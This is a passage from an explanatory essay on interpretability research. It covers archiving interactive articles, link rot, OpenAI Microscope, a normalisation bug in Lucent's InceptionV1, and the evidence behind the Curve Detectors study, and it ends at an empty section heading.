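A PDF contains nearly everything a computer needs to display it. An interactive article also needs a browser that still runs its code, and often needs libraries, data or maps from other websites. Browser makers release new versions every few weeks, and sometimes remove old functions or tighten the rules on what a page may do, which breaks code that worked when the article was published. The most drastic example was Flash, once a common format for animations and games, which the main browsers dropped around the end of 2020.

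Part of a page can also break while the rest still works. Conlen noticed a group of desktop readers who tried to use the guitar and then did nothing else. He suspected a bug in Chrome's audio functions, which some readers had reported. The text would have loaded normally for these readers, but the article's main figure may have been silent.

The Parametric Press tried to protect its articles by offering each one as a WARC (Web ARChive) file. The file records the server's reply to every request the browser makes, whether that reply is text, a script, an image or a table of data. For the second issue, the magazine used WACZ, a newer format that packages these recordings with an index. Webrecorder's *Web Archives as Digital Publications / Digital Publications as Web Archives* (2020) describes how Conlen and a Webrecorder developer captured each article. To replay an article, a program answers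 the browser's requests from the file, so the article works without an internet connection or the magazine's server.

A simulation that runs inside the browser survives this process because the archive contains its code, which can calculate new results. A figure that depends on a live server may not survive, because the archive contains only the server's replies to requests made during the recording. For example, if a figure sends the reader's sentence to a language model on a server and displays the activations, the archive could replay the result for a sentence typed during the recording. It could not produce a result for a new sentence, because it would not contain the model.

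Many feature pages are easier to save because they show stored results. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, an archivist could request every page and save each response. The same method would work for a map that loads new pieces as the reader zooms in, as long as someone loads every piece during the recording.

Parametric Press is too confident in promising that readers will be able to run its archived articles "at any point in the future". A WARC file preserves an article's code but not the browser needed to run it. If browsers stop supporting that code, readers will also need an old browser or a program that imitates one.

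### How many links die

Even if an article stays intact, the pages it links to can disappear from their addresses (link rot) or change while their addresses still work (content drift). Researchers call the two together reference rot.

Klein and colleagues found in *Scholarly Context Not Found* (2014) that one in five articles in science, technology and medicine suffered from reference rot. That figure includes articles with no web links. Among those that cited web pages, the proportion was seven in ten (*Reference Rot Is Worse Than You Think*, 2016). The researchers reported on an LSE blog that, in a follow-up study, 75 per cent of the web content cited in papers from 2012 had changed by August 2015. Some of those changes were probably trivial, but a reader can't tell without an old copy. The researchers proposed Robust Links, which add the date of citation and the address of an archived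 copy to an ordinary link. For a feature page, the archived copy would preserve the label and examples that the author saw.

Newer studies cover links to software and data, which matter most to interpretability articles. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) reports that 9.4 per cent of the code, data and other materials accompanying papers from 2017 to 2022 had become unavailable. The loss was 29.8 per cent for papers from 2017 and 4.8 per cent for those from 2022. Age is probably the main cause, although authors may also have switched to better hosts. The host matters, since 32.6 per cent of links to temporary drives were dead, compared with 11.8 per cent of links to personal homepages.

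Code on dedicated hosting sites lasts better. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) cites a study by Escamilla and colleagues, who found that about 94 per cent of the links they checked to such sites still worked. Software Heritage, an archive of source code, held about 68 per cent. But hosting sites can also close, as Google Code did.

DOIs should last longer than ordinary links. In *Measuring data rot* (2024), a study of data shared by researchers at one university, 5.9 per cent of ordinary web links had failed but only 1.7 per cent of DOIs. The researchers first tested the links with a program, which failed to open 152 of them. Sixty of these worked when tried by hand, so studies that rely entirely on automatic checks may exaggerate link rot.

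Other studies found much higher losses. Miller (2022), in *The Putrefaction of Digital Scholarship*, examined 2,500 articles from five broad fields and found that 36 per cent of links and 37 per cent of DOIs were broken. This is hard to reconcile with the university study, especially on DOIs. *The continued problem of URL decay* reports a loss of 36.1 per cent in health care management journals, down from 49.3 per cent in a study 13 years earlier. A sensible estimate is that around 5 per cent of links to research code or data break within a year or two, and perhaps a quarter or more within five or six years, with large differences between hosts.

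Links in papers are difficult to count accurately. Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues (2026), in *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents*, collected 2,338 links by hand from 200 papers and compared ways of finding them automatically. Studies that search only a PDF's visible text miss many links that a reader could click, because the file stores the addresses behind clickable words separately. Obadage and colleagues also examined about 365,000 papers and found that the number of links per paper rose sharply after 2015, so papers now have more links that could break.

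### Readers with disabilities

Some people cannot use an interactive figure even when it works. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, can handle ordinary text but usually need extra descriptions to convey a chart. Animation that follows the reader's scrolling can cause motion sickness. Readers who navigate with a keyboard cannot see details that appear only on hover unless the author provides another way to open them. In the interview with Storybench, Conlen also worried about pages that are too large for a slow mobile connection.

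Conlen's later tool, Fidyll, generates several versions of an article from one source file, including a low-motion web page, a static PDF and a narrated video with subtitles. The static versions are easier to archive, and they contain extra pictures so that readers can see a figure's important states without operating it. The synthetic narrator often mispronounced technical words such as "Gaussian", and Conlen acknowledges that making interactive graphics work with screen readers remains a major challenge. He evaluated Fidyll by making three articles and measuring how much markup it saved, which averaged 88 per cent. That saving is useful to authors, but it doesn't measure how well the alternative versions work for disabled readers.

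Optimised images in interpretability articles are particularly hard to describe for blind readers. A description such as "a car wheel" gives them the author's interpretation of the neuron without the evidence. A better description would mention the shapes and colours in the image, then describe several dataset examples, including any that don't fit the interpretation. Language models are easier because their dataset examples are already text, although an author who marks strong activations with colour needs to give the numbers as well.

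## OpenAI Microscope: a public page for every neuron

In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website that showed what individual neurons in a small set of image networks respond to. Every neuron had its own web address. The main contributors were Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, a founding editor of Distill. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* (2020) quoted the site's introduction, which gave its main purpose as "providing persistent, shared artifacts" for comparing models over the long term.

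### Models, neurons and techniques

OpenAI's announcement gives the number of networks as eight in one place and nine in another. InfoQ (2020) reported eight, VentureBeat reported nine, and The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) gave both. One possible explanation is that the set included a second version of AlexNet, trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, and that some counts left it out.

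The other networks included InceptionV1 and a version of ResNet. OpenAI compared them to the "model organisms" that biologists study in great detail, such as fruit flies. Even this small set came to hundreds of thousands of neurons and millions of images.

A visitor to Microscope chose a location in a network and a technique for examining it. The site drew each network as a graph of connected layers, and visitors could open a layer to see its hundreds of units. The location limited the choice of technique. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) quotes the site's explanation that feature visualisation works on a unit but not on the whole layer that contains it. Microscope also offered DeepDream, a 2015 method that exaggerates the patterns a network detects and is better suited to whole layers.

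For a single unit, a visitor could see an optimised image, dataset examples and tuning curves. To make a tuning curve, researchers draw simple images that differ in one property, such as the angle of a line, and plot how strongly the unit responds to each. An optimised image shows only what excites a unit most, whereas a tuning curve also shows how quickly the response fades. Neuroscientists have long used such plots for animal neurons. Olah and colleagues thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about why they weren't using tuning curves.

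The pictures are much easier to interpret in some layers than others. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* recommends layer 4c of InceptionV1 as the best place to start, because the neurons there respond to recognisable things such as palm trees, houses and wheels. In layer 5b, near the end of the network, the optimised images are mostly "nonsensical collages". Microscope gave neurons in both layers a page, but a reader can conclude much less from the pages for layer 5b.

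### Checking the car detector

OpenAI's example is a car detector (4c:447) built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). Each neuron is linked to its own page, where a reader can check whether its name fits. On the page for 4b:373, a reader could look through the dataset examples for round objects other than wheels, since another neuron in layer 4b responds to billiard balls. The page for 4b:237 might show whether the neuron responds to house windows as well as car windows. On the page for 4c:447, the reader could look for lorries, trains or objects unrelated to vehicles.

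Without the numbers, the reader might not even find the right neurons. *Feature Visualization* mentions "many wheel detectors" in layer 4c alone.

Readers could not confirm from the pages that the car detector is built from the other two. A photograph of a car would excite both a wheel detector and a car detector even if the network did not connect them. To check the connection, a reader needs the weights. Olah and colleagues had discussed the same car detector a month earlier in *Zoom In*, where the neurons in the figure link to a different tool, a weight explorer. The figure also shows a third input, 4b:491, which OpenAI's one-sentence version omits.

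The weights also contain information about position. A neuron in an image network has a separate weight for each position in a small window, so the same input can excite it in one place and inhibit it in another. According to Olah and colleagues, the car detector looks for wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. Suppose the weights were as follows. (These numbers are invented, and a real neuron has many more positions and inputs.)

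| Input | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel detector | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Window detector | 0.7 | −0.4 |

If the wheel detector's activation is 2 and the window detector's is 1, a car the right way up gives 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.7 = 2.3. An upside-down car gives 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × (−0.4) = −1.4, which ReLU changes to 0. The weights show this arrangement directly, whereas the optimised image of the car detector might only hint at it.

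Even the weights in *Zoom In* are a simplification. For many neurons in InceptionV1, the network first condenses the previous layer into fewer channels and applies ReLU, then combines those channels across neighbouring positions. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights and show the product, which ignores the ReLU in between. If a condensed channel is negative on some photograph, ReLU sets it to zero, and a connection that looks strong in the figure contributes nothing through that channel.

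The best way to test the claim is to zero the weights from 4b:373 and check whether 4c:447 responds less to cars with visible wheels, as it should if the claim is right. Olah and colleagues argue that such tests make claims about small groups of neurons falsifiable, and they planned one for a group that detects dogs' heads. Microscope held only images made in advance, so readers had to load the network and write code to try this on the car detector.

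### Why OpenAI made neurons linkable

Researchers could already make these images with Lucid, which OpenAI used for all of Microscope's visualisations, but doing so was tedious. OpenAI estimated that Microscope cut the time it took to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds. The team credited this speed with helping them discover high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These neurons probably help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. This is only one example, from the people who built the site, but it is plausible because nobody had predicted these neurons, so somebody had to come across them while browsing.

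The second reason was to let readers check published claims immediately, which works only if the links lead to the neurons in question. *Zoom In* compares curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks, as evidence that different networks learn similar features. In a PDF copy of the article, only five of the links in this comparison lead to a specific neuron, and all five neurons are in InceptionV1. Three other links lead only to a layer, and the rest go to Microscope's general list of models. The article came out before Microscope, so the less specific links may have been placeholders. Still, a reader of that copy who doubted the pictures from AlexNet would have had to search for the neurons by hand.

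Links also make clear which network a claim is about. Researchers at different institutions may have downloaded different copies of InceptionV1, which is the real problem behind OpenAI's joke about the model's five versions. A Microscope link removed the ambiguity because everyone who followed it saw the same images. A paper that gives only "4c:447", without the link, leaves the version unclear.

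OpenAI also wanted to keep interpretability cheap. Visualising networks systematically can take hundreds of hours on a GPU, a chip that runs neural networks quickly, which is a small expense for OpenAI but a large one for a student. Using Microscope's stored images avoids this expense, but it also means relying on OpenAI's settings.

### Whether Microscope still works

It is unclear whether Microscope still works. In August 2026, OpenAI's announcement still linked to the site and to the three neurons in the car example, but those links may be dead. The home page, neuron pages and images could fail separately, so confirming that the site works would require a dated check of all three.

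The evidence for the car detector is spread over several servers. Distill hosts the article, the weight explorer is in Google's cloud storage, and the optimised images and dataset examples are on OpenAI's site. If OpenAI's site failed, a reader might still be able to inspect the weights but not see what the neurons respond to. Distill's 2017 appendix would partly replace the site, because it covers layers 3a to 5b of InceptionV1 but not the other networks.

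Readers can also make a new image. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* does this for a neuron in layer block4_conv1 and puts the result next to Microscope's. The two pictures appear to show the same feature, though they are not identical, which is expected because the result depends on the starting noise and the settings. The comparison covers only one neuron, and the person who made the new image judged the match by eye, but it suggests that losing a stored picture matters less than losing track of the network it came from.

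### Lucid and its PyTorch port

Lucid is no longer maintained. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists its GitHub repository as archived (read-only) and dates the last update to February 2023. Lucid needs TensorFlow 1, the first version of Google's machine-learning library. Google's notebook service, Colab, no longer supports that version, so the original Lucid notebooks don't run there without changes. A volunteer has adapted a copy of Lucid for TensorFlow 2.

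Many researchers now use PyTorch, a rival library. In May 2020, a month after Microscope's release, a programmer with no connection to OpenAI began adapting Lucid for PyTorch under the name Lucent. Lucent was last updated in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, and its documentation still describes it as "pre-alpha", meaning very early in development. It includes a copy of InceptionV1, and users can request a neuron by layer and number, as on Microscope.

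Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, wanted to apply sparse autoencoders to exactly the network that Olah and colleagues had studied. A comparison with the original showed that Lucent's copy differed in its local response normalisation, a step that reduces an activation when nearby channels are also active. The step replaces the activation $a_i$ of channel $i$ with

$$b_i = \frac{a_i}{\left(k + \alpha \sum_j a_j^2\right)^{\beta}}$$

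where the sum runs over neighbouring channels at the same position, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The correction that Gorton submitted to Lucent, *fix parameters for LocalResponseNorm0 and LocalResponseNorm1* (liv0617, 2024), gives the original values as $k = 2$, $\alpha = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 0.5$. PyTorch divides $\alpha$ by the number of channels in the sum, which is ten here, so a PyTorch copy needs $\alpha = 0.001$ to produce the same result. Lucent had the wrong values for both $\alpha$ and $k$.

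For example, suppose a channel has an activation of 100 and the sum of squares is 50,000. With the original constants, the denominator is the square root of 2 + 5, and the activation falls to about 38. If a programmer copies $\alpha$ into PyTorch without multiplying it by ten, the denominator is the square root of 2 + 0.5, and the activation falls only to about 63.

InceptionV1 applies this step twice, both times before layer mixed3a. The errors therefore affect all later layers, including those with the wheel, window and car detectors. Gorton wrote that they "significantly modify model behaviour", but the network still runs without an error message. They became obvious when Gorton tried to reproduce published plots of how curve neurons respond to artificial curves. Lucent's copy gave very different plots, and the corrected copy's plots matched the published ones.

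Lucent's maintainer, who had not worked on the project for a long time, thanked Gorton and asked for a minimal example to test the change. Gorton replied that a rigorous test would require comparison with a trusted PyTorch copy, and none existed. The correction was still waiting for approval in March 2026. Studies that used Lucent's InceptionV1 without the correction may therefore describe a slightly different network from the one on Microscope, even though the neuron numbers are the same. Researchers could guard against this by publishing a neuron's exact activation on a test photograph, which anyone with another copy of the network could check in seconds.

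Gorton's paper also shows that old neuron numbers can remain useful. It identifies neurons from the 2020 articles by layer and number, including neuron 44 in layer conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues could not categorise. The sparse autoencoder splits this neuron into several features, which respond to brightness changes in various directions, colour contrasts and stripes.

### New InceptionV1 browsers in 2026

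By August 2026, Akanksha Devkar had published a new Inception V1 Microscope on Hugging Face, covering 5,804 neurons. For each one, it shows an optimised image and, in order, the ten ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most, each with a crop of the region most responsible for the activation. This restores the main content of a Microscope page for the network that interpretability articles cite most, but not the tuning curves or the other networks.

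The old numbers probably still match. Devkar's figure of 5,804 neurons is the total for the twelve main layers of Lucid's copy of InceptionV1. The original design has 5,808, because its layer mixed4a has 512 channels instead of 508. The new site also uses Lucid's layer names. But Lucent's copy has the same layers and the same number of neurons, so the match doesn't rule out the normalisation errors.

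A reader can test the numbering with three neurons that earlier articles describe. Channel 447 of mixed4c should respond to cars, channel 373 of mixed4b to wheels, and channel 55 of mixed4e to both cats and cars. If the new site numbered its channels differently, all three would almost certainly look wrong. The test could miss the normalisation errors, since a car detector with slightly wrong activations would probably still respond to cars.

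Youngjin Shin's playground, also called *Feature Visualization* and online by June 2026, covers more than 1,500 InceptionV1 units. Visitors can choose images optimised for a channel, a whole layer or one of the network's output categories. The playground is a good way to learn the technique, but it is less useful for checking a published claim because its introduction doesn't specify which copy of InceptionV1 it uses or whether it numbers units as Microscope does.

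The *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* is a similar project for CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. It holds up to 100 top images for each of 2,560 neurons. Each file name includes the image's rank, its activation and its position in ImageNet, so another researcher can find the original photograph and recompute the activation. The sample web address in the instructions still contains the placeholder "your-username", so anyone who copies it unchanged will get an error.

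None of these projects repairs the links in older articles, which still point to OpenAI's site. If those links fail, a reader of *Zoom In* has to find the neuron's layer and number in the article and look them up by hand in a new neuron browser.

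## The Curve Detectors article: how the evidence for one neuron was built up

Nick Cammarata and five colleagues at OpenAI expected to spend a week studying ten neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, but the work took months. Distill published their article, *Curve Detectors*, in 2020. It concentrates on neuron 379 of layer mixed3b (3b:379) and uses several kinds of experiment to test whether "curve detector" describes it accurately.

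### Pictures as names

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), a companion article by the same six researchers, covers all 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers and sorts them into families, such as lines, curves and colour contrasts. The families are provisional. The researchers studied some neurons closely but looked at many others for only a few minutes.

It is hard to remember what hundreds of numbered neurons do, so the article represents each one by its optimised image. The researchers compare the image to a variable name in a computer program. A programmer understands "price times quantity" faster than "x17 times x42", although the names don't affect the result. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), a later article in the series, compares a network's weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program. These normally contain no variable names, so anyone trying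 to understand them has to invent some.

A picture can label a neuron better than a word can. An automatic labelling method matched neuron 3b:372 most closely with cats, but the neuron seems to respond to whiskers pointing left. However, the researchers warn that a picture doesn't capture everything the neuron does.

Clicking on a picture of a neuron shows its weights to the 50 neurons in the previous layer and the 50 in the next layer to which it is most strongly connected. The researchers offer this so that readers can check for cherry-picking. For example, one figure shows a small-circle detector in layer mixed3a built from early curve detectors and a cruder circle detector. A reader can click on it to see whether its other strong inputs are related to circles.

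The size of the weights determines which 50 neurons appear, so the article can't leave out an inconvenient one. But layer mixed3a has 256 neurons, so the list for a neuron in mixed3b omits about four-fifths of its possible inputs, and their small weights can add up. The list also ignores how often each input is active, and an input with a large weight has little influence if it is rarely active.

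### Four claims about ten neurons

In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether neurons respond to things that people can name. Nearly everyone accepted that the first layers contain edge detectors, but many doubted reports of neurons that detect ears or faces. According to Olah and colleagues, some sceptics thought that networks rely mainly on texture or on patterns too subtle for people to see. Curves are a useful test case because they are only slightly more complex than edges, they are easy to draw, and the neurons that detect them are close enough to the pixels for researchers to trace every step between them. InceptionV1 was trained only to sort photographs into categories, not to find curves.

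Cammarata and his colleagues divided "these neurons detect curves" into four claims, because a sceptic might accept some and reject others.

| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves themselves excite the neurons, not something that often accompanies curves | Optimised images and attribution |
| Generality | The neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures | Drawn curves |
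| Purity | The neurons have no important second function | Photographs from the whole range of activations, labelled by hand, and attribution |
| Family | Together, the neurons cover every orientation | Tuning curves |

### Images made to excite the neuron

The optimised image for a curve detector shows a curve with contrasting colours on its two sides. The image is evidence that this pattern causes the neuron to fire. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) makes the same argument about the optimised images for 15 neurons in layer mixed3a.

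One image could still miss a second kind of input. The researchers therefore optimised several images at once and rewarded them for being different, maximising

$$\sum_i a(x_i) \;-\; \mu \sum_{i \neq j} s(x_i, x_j)$$

where $a(x_i)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x_i$, $s(x_i, x_j)$ measures how similar two images are in the patterns of activation they produce, and $\mu$ sets how heavily similarity counts. The second sum is the diversity term. For the polysemantic neuron 4e:55, optimised images had shown cats, foxes and cars. For the curve detectors, every image still showed a curve.

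This is strong evidence against the curve detectors responding about equally to two different things. It is weaker evidence against a minor second function, because the program still pushes every image towards a high activation. The images also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which the name "curve detector" leaves out. The researchers call this "combing" and could not explain it. It might reflect wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, or be a side effect of how the network constructs the neurons.

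### Photographs from the whole range

The researchers ran ImageNet through the network to see how 3b:379 behaves on ordinary photographs, and recorded the neuron's value before ReLU. A neuron "fires" when this value is above zero. The average value was about −200, and the neuron fired in 11 per cent of cases. Values before ReLU distinguish a neuron that almost fired from one that other neurons strongly inhibited, whereas ReLU sets both to zero.

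The researchers then sampled photographs at random from each part of the range and arranged them in order. The photographs with the highest values contained curves like the one in the optimised image. Those with low positive values contained flawed curves that were, for example, too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Around zero, most photographs contained straight lines or no arcs, though a few had curves about 45 degrees off the neuron's preferred orientation. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees off.

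The top examples would have looked just as convincing if the neuron had also responded weakly to dozens of unrelated things. Examples from the full range of activations make this less likely, because the curves deteriorate gradually as the activation falls. They also show that curves in the wrong orientation suppress the neuron, which can't be seen in the top examples.

### The clock problem

Many of the photographs that activate neuron 3b:379 most strongly are of clocks. A reader who saw only those might reasonably call it a clock detector. An activation is a single number for a whole patch of a photograph, so it doesn't show whether the rim, the hands or the numerals caused it.

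The researchers used attribution to find out. The neuron's value before ReLU is a weighted sum, so they could calculate each term separately:

$$c_{i,p} = w_{i,p}\, h_{i,p}$$

Here $h_{i,p}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the previous layer at position $p$, $w_{i,p}$ is the weight from there to 3b:379, and $c_{i,p}$ is the contribution. In an invented example, an early curve detector has an activation of 30 at the rim of a clock and a weight of 2, while a texture neuron has an activation of 50 at the numerals and a weight of 0.1. The curve detector contributes 60 and the texture neuron only 5, even though the texture neuron is more active.

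The researchers took the absolute value of each contribution and used feature visualisation to turn the whole set into a picture. Readers can click to switch between the photographs and these pictures. The pictures show curves, so the neuron probably responds to the round shape of a clock rather than to clocks in general.

The calculation is slightly less exact than the article suggests because it leaves out a ReLU between the two layers, as do the weights in *Zoom In*.

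### Over 800 photographs labelled by hand

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 photographs without seeing their activations. He drew a fixed number at random from each 100-unit band of activation, since a plain random sample would have contained hardly any photographs that strongly activated the neuron. He sorted the photographs into four groups: a curve in roughly the neuron's preferred orientation, an imperfect version of such a curve, a curve more than 45 degrees off, or no curve at all.

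The labelled groups separated cleanly by activation, but the neuron also fired for some photographs that Cammarata had labelled as having no curve. Attribution pictures revealed faint curves in many of them. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages and could not tell faint curves from illusions. The article concludes that in these cases 3b:379 seems to be "a superhuman curve detector".

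That may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the blind labels. The strongest inputs to 3b:379 are earlier curve and line detectors, so its attribution pictures will tend to contain curves and lines whatever is in the photograph. They show that the earlier detectors were active, but not that they were correct. A better check would be to have someone else label enlarged versions of the same photographs without seeing the attribution pictures. This would also address the problem that the only labeller knew what the neuron was supposed to detect.

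### Where the 55 per cent comes from

The labelled photographs overrepresent strong activations, so the researchers had to correct for how common each level of activation is in ImageNet.

First, it is usually silent. The inputs to 3b:379 add up to −200 on average, and only unusually favourable patches raise the total above zero. If the totals followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 163, zero would be 1.23 standard deviations above the average, and 11 per cent of patches would exceed it. (The 163 is invented to match the two published figures.)

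Second, the neuron usually fires weakly. Its positive activations follow an exponential distribution, so each equal increase in activation reduces the number of patches that exceed it by the same factor. For example, if half the patches that make the neuron fire produce activations above 70, a quarter produce activations above 140 and an eighth above 210.

The table applies this to 100,000 patches. Apart from the 11 per cent, the numbers are invented, and "curves" includes imperfect ones.

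| Response | Patches | Average activation | Total output | Share that are curves | Output from curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89,000 | 0 | 0 | Not needed | 0 |
| Weak | 8,000 | 50 | 400,000 | 20% | 80,000 |
| Moderate | 2,500 | 200 | 500,000 | 65% | 325,000 |
| Strong | 500 | 400 | 200,000 | 100% | 200,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 11 | 1,100,000 | | 605,000 |

Only 3,725 (34 per cent) of the 11,000 patches that make the neuron fire contain curves. But these patches have higher activations, so they produce 605,000 (55 per cent) of the 1,100,000 units of output. The researchers did the same kind of calculation with the real data, multiplying each activation by its probability to get its contribution to the neuron's average output, or expected value. They found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of that average.

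"Curve Detectors" does not report the neuron's recall, the share of all curves that it detects. In the example, if a labeller mistakenly saw curves in just 2 per cent of the 89,000 silent patches, that would add 1,780 false curves, more than three times the number of strong responses, and recall would mostly reflect labelling errors.

### What the other 45 per cent may be

The researchers attribute the rest of the output to labelling errors and to noisy photographs that make the neuron misfire. Some of it may also come from straight edges, since the article's experiments with drawings show that an edge in the right orientation partly excites a curve detector. A straight line is a curve with an infinite radius, so whether this response counts as a mistake depends on how strictly one defines a curve.

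The remaining possibility is that the neuron has a second function that nobody has noticed. The diversity term makes a strong second function unlikely, but weak responses are harder to explain. In the example, weak responses make up about two-thirds of the output that doesn't come from curves, and they are also the responses for which Cammarata had the most trouble seeing what was in the photograph.

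How much this matters depends on how the network uses weak activations. Some parts of InceptionV1 use max pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in a neighbourhood, so a weak response often has no effect. The researchers therefore regard 55 per cent as a conservative figure. Even so, the evidence for purity is much better for strong activations than for weak ones.

### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

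To test the claim that the ten curve detectors form a family, the researchers rotated photographs that excite one of them. That neuron's activation peaked at one orientation and fell on either side. As one neuron stopped firing, the next one started. This joint tuning curve is good evidence that the ten neurons respond to rotated versions of the same shape, because only the angle of the photographs changed.

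Photographs have no labels for radius or orientation, so the researchers also drew their own curves. They varied both properties and plotted each neuron's response as a heatmap. The strongest activations were as much as 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on ImageNet, and came from drawings with a similar orientation and curvature to the curve in its optimised image. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. The drawings are better evidence of generality than any collection of photographs could be, because the researchers changed one property at a time.

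The heatmaps look like triangles with ragged edges. They are triangular because a tight curve contains more orientations than a shallow one and therefore excites a given neuron over a wider range of angles. The ragged edges indicate that the neurons don't detect curves very robustly, since a barely visible change to a drawing can alter the activation by several standard deviations.

The researchers also tested angles to check whether the neurons respond to any bent line. An angle excited a curve detector when one of its sides lined up with the preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. The response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner in steps.

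Cammarata devised the radial tuning curve to compare whole families of neurons. It plots every neuron in a family on one circle, with orientation as the direction and activation as the distance from the centre. In layers conv2d2 and mixed3a, the curve detectors also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but those in mixed3b do not. The plot for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, which counts against the claim that the ten neurons cover every orientation. The article suggests that "double curve" neurons, which respond to two different orientations, help fill the gaps.

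Neurons in the next layer are harder to name. Neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward curves, but it also has puzzling responses at two other angles. Its dataset examples show the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so "tilted circle detector" fits better. The researchers use this example to show that naming a neuron is partly a matter of judgement.

### Rebuilding the neurons by hand

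The experiments so far examine only the neuron's inputs and output. Olah and colleagues also give three arguments based on the weights. First, the weights make sense as a way of detecting curves. At each point along its preferred curve, a detector in mixed3b has positive weights from earlier curve detectors with a similar orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Second, later neurons use the curve detectors to detect shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.

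The third and most demanding argument is that researchers who understand the method should be able to write the weights themselves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set a network's weights by hand and compared its curve neurons with the natural ones on drawn curves. The artificial neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did across a range of radii and orientations, but handled colours and textures less well.

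The hand-built version shows that the proposed method is enough to detect curves. The original could also have another function, since it has many smaller weights that the hand-built version omits and that Olah and colleagues say they do not understand.

Few neurons will ever be studied this closely, and Cammarata and his colleagues argue that most don't need to be, since they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. They think an optimised image and dataset examples, like those on Microscope, are together strong evidence of what a neuron does. But the clocks in their own article show how a neuron's top examples can suggest the wrong name for it, and later researchers ran tests with people to see how well such pictures work.

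### The missing curve detectors

The gaps in mixed3b remained until Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 in 2024, after correcting the errors in Lucent's copy of the network. The dictionary for mixed3b had eight features for every neuron in the part of the layer it covered. Gorton repeated the 2020 tests with the same kind of drawn curves and radial plots. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others filled gaps by responding to orientations that no single neuron detected.

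The network therefore did represent these orientations, but as combinations of neurons, so no one could have found them by looking through neuron pages one at a time, however good the pages were.

Gorton also examined 3b:359, a double curve neuron. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: a curve in one orientation, a curve in the other, and a double curve. The third looked like a failure of the method, so Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on active features. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the two single curve features rose. This suggests that 3b:359 carries two separate features, but also shows that a feature's strength depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

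Gorton followed the 2020 article in sampling dataset examples from the whole range of activations, using ten equal intervals between zero and the highest. Gorton describes the results as examples and does not try to show systematically how common they are.

A second study supports the families that researchers sorted by hand in 2020. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on mixed3b's responses to 32 rotated and mirrored versions of each photograph. The method can recognise when two features are rotated copies of each other, and a map based on these comparisons grouped the features into clusters that largely matched the earlier families. The method also distinguished curves from lines without labels, since a line feature matched itself after half a turn and a curve feature only after a full turn.

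### Ten detectors or one circle

Even if a larger dictionary finds more curve detectors, there may be no fixed number to find. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained only on points on a circle. They kept improving as they divided the circle among more features, each active on a smaller arc, and the improvement levelled off only after dozens of features.

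Orientation is also circular, since a curve that turns through 360 degrees is back where it started. Suppose the network stores an orientation $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and a neuron computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\theta - \varphi) - 0.8\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is its preferred orientation. (The 0.8 is invented.) The neuron fires only when $\theta$ is within about 37 degrees of $\varphi$, so it looks like a detector for one kind of curve. Ten such neurons, spaced 36 degrees apart, would cover the circle. So would 50 with a higher threshold, and neither number would be a fact about the circle itself.

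In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, found evidence for something like this in InceptionV1. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but each entry in its dictionary is a block of several directions that switch on together. One block responded to curves in every orientation, and the position within the block indicated the curve's orientation. They conclude that the neurons of 2020 and the features of 2024 are fragments of one continuous structure.

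The structure is more complicated than a plain circle. Fel and colleagues let the block use 16 dimensions and separated its response to drawn curves into components that repeat once, twice, three times or more per full turn. The first three accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation. A neuron that reads the second component would respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees, which could explain why some curve neurons do so. This kind of analysis can describe any closed loop if it uses enough components, so the evidence is how much of the variation the first three account for. The researchers report that the result is far from what a random baseline gives.

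Other networks also have curve detectors. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses radial tuning curves to examine a vision transformer, an image network with a very different design from InceptionV1. The transformer's second layer has features that each respond to curves at a specific angle and together cover all angles.

The later work does not contradict the experiments on 3b:379, which still fires for curves in one orientation. But it does change what a reader should conclude from the neuron's page, which describes one way of reading the network's information about curves. The reader would have to compare it with the pages for other curve neurons to see that the neurons form a circle.

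## Experiments on whether feature visualisations and top examples mislead readers

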